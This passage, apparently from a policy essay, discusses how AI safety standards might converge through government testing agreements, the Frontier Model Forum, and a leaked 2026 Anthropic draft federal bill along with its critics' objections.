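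The government has other ways to pressure labs. CSIS reports that an order issued in June 2026 set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to models before release. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If all five expect the same tests, they have a reason to prepare in similar ways, which would bring the content of their standards closer together. But in August the government would not publish the evaluation framework it had reviewed with the labs, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A lab outside the arrangement would therefore find it hard to match the tests.

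### An agreement among the labs

The labs could also enforce a standard themselves by withholding benefits from labs that don't follow it. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing they have to a body that could do this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members work on shared methods for testing models and managing risk. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

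Sharing this kind of information has a network effect, because each new member gives the others one more lab to learn from. If one member finds a new way around its filters, the others can check whether it works on their own models before an attacker tries it. If labs had to meet a minimum standard to get these warnings, they would have a reason to meet it, and that reason would grow with each new member.

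The Forum has made little use of membership in this way. It asks members to show a commitment to safety, but their frameworks are quite different. Strict entry rules would also have a drawback, because a warning about a new attack protects the public only if it reaches the labs that need it, including careless ones. Competition law limits what rivals can agree to. They can usually share safety information and develop technical standards, but an agreement to delay products looks much more like a cartel, which is one reason Amodei wants the government's help with pacing.

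### Does the leader write the rules?

If a law forces labs to adopt a common standard, the leading labs have a strong reason to influence it. They know the technology better than legislators do, and a lab would have to change almost nothing to comply with a rule that copies its existing practice. Britain was in a similar position at the Paris conference of 1867, where its delegates could vote for a gold standard that Britain already had.

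Anthropic published a proposal in 2025 that it hoped legislators would use. CSIS compared nine schemes and judged this proposal and the Seoul commitments to be the two lightest. It was surprised that only Anthropic's proposal left out measures to protect model weights. CSIS adds that companies may prefer a light framework because they want flexibility, not because they want to do less.

The objection became much sharper in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its terms. Independent evaluators would check labs' models and would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. No other agency could suspend a model, and to block one the department would have to persuade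 a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes two main criticisms, the first being that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering labs the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The accord may have the same problem, since companies hire the evaluators there too.

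Hashim's second criticism is that the draft made dangerous models very hard to block. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but Anthropic's would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules.

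Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied for the company, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino said the company would rewrite the part on state laws to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. The thresholds for damage and deaths came from California law, and Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. Cimino defended the courts'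 role in blocking models, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it.

Mowshowitz thought this missed the point. He argued that courts can weigh harm against benefit for ordinary hazards, but some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He took the danger of abuse seriously but thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

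Anthropic had recent reasons to worry about abuse. In June the government had used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from two of Anthropic's models, and the company's dispute with the Defense Department was only months old. Hashim, too, describes the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from an unpredictable administration. That motive is different from wanting to burden competitors, and critics complained that the draft required too little of every lab, not that it favoured Anthropic. But the motive still supports the objection, because the company drafted a national safety rule around a danger to itself, and the rule would have been weaker as a result.

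The episode also shows how outsiders can limit a leader's influence. Anthropic promised changes within days of publication. But it had circulated the draft privately, and the critics could respond only because someone leaked it.

At the end of November Amodei proposed principles for a stricter law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators in every frontier lab, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that these ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Anthropic has asked for less than safety advocates want but more than many others will accept, so it can't simply write the rules it prefers.

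Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support for it. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had refused to sign the EU's code. The resulting agreement had no penalties, and all six companies could accept it.
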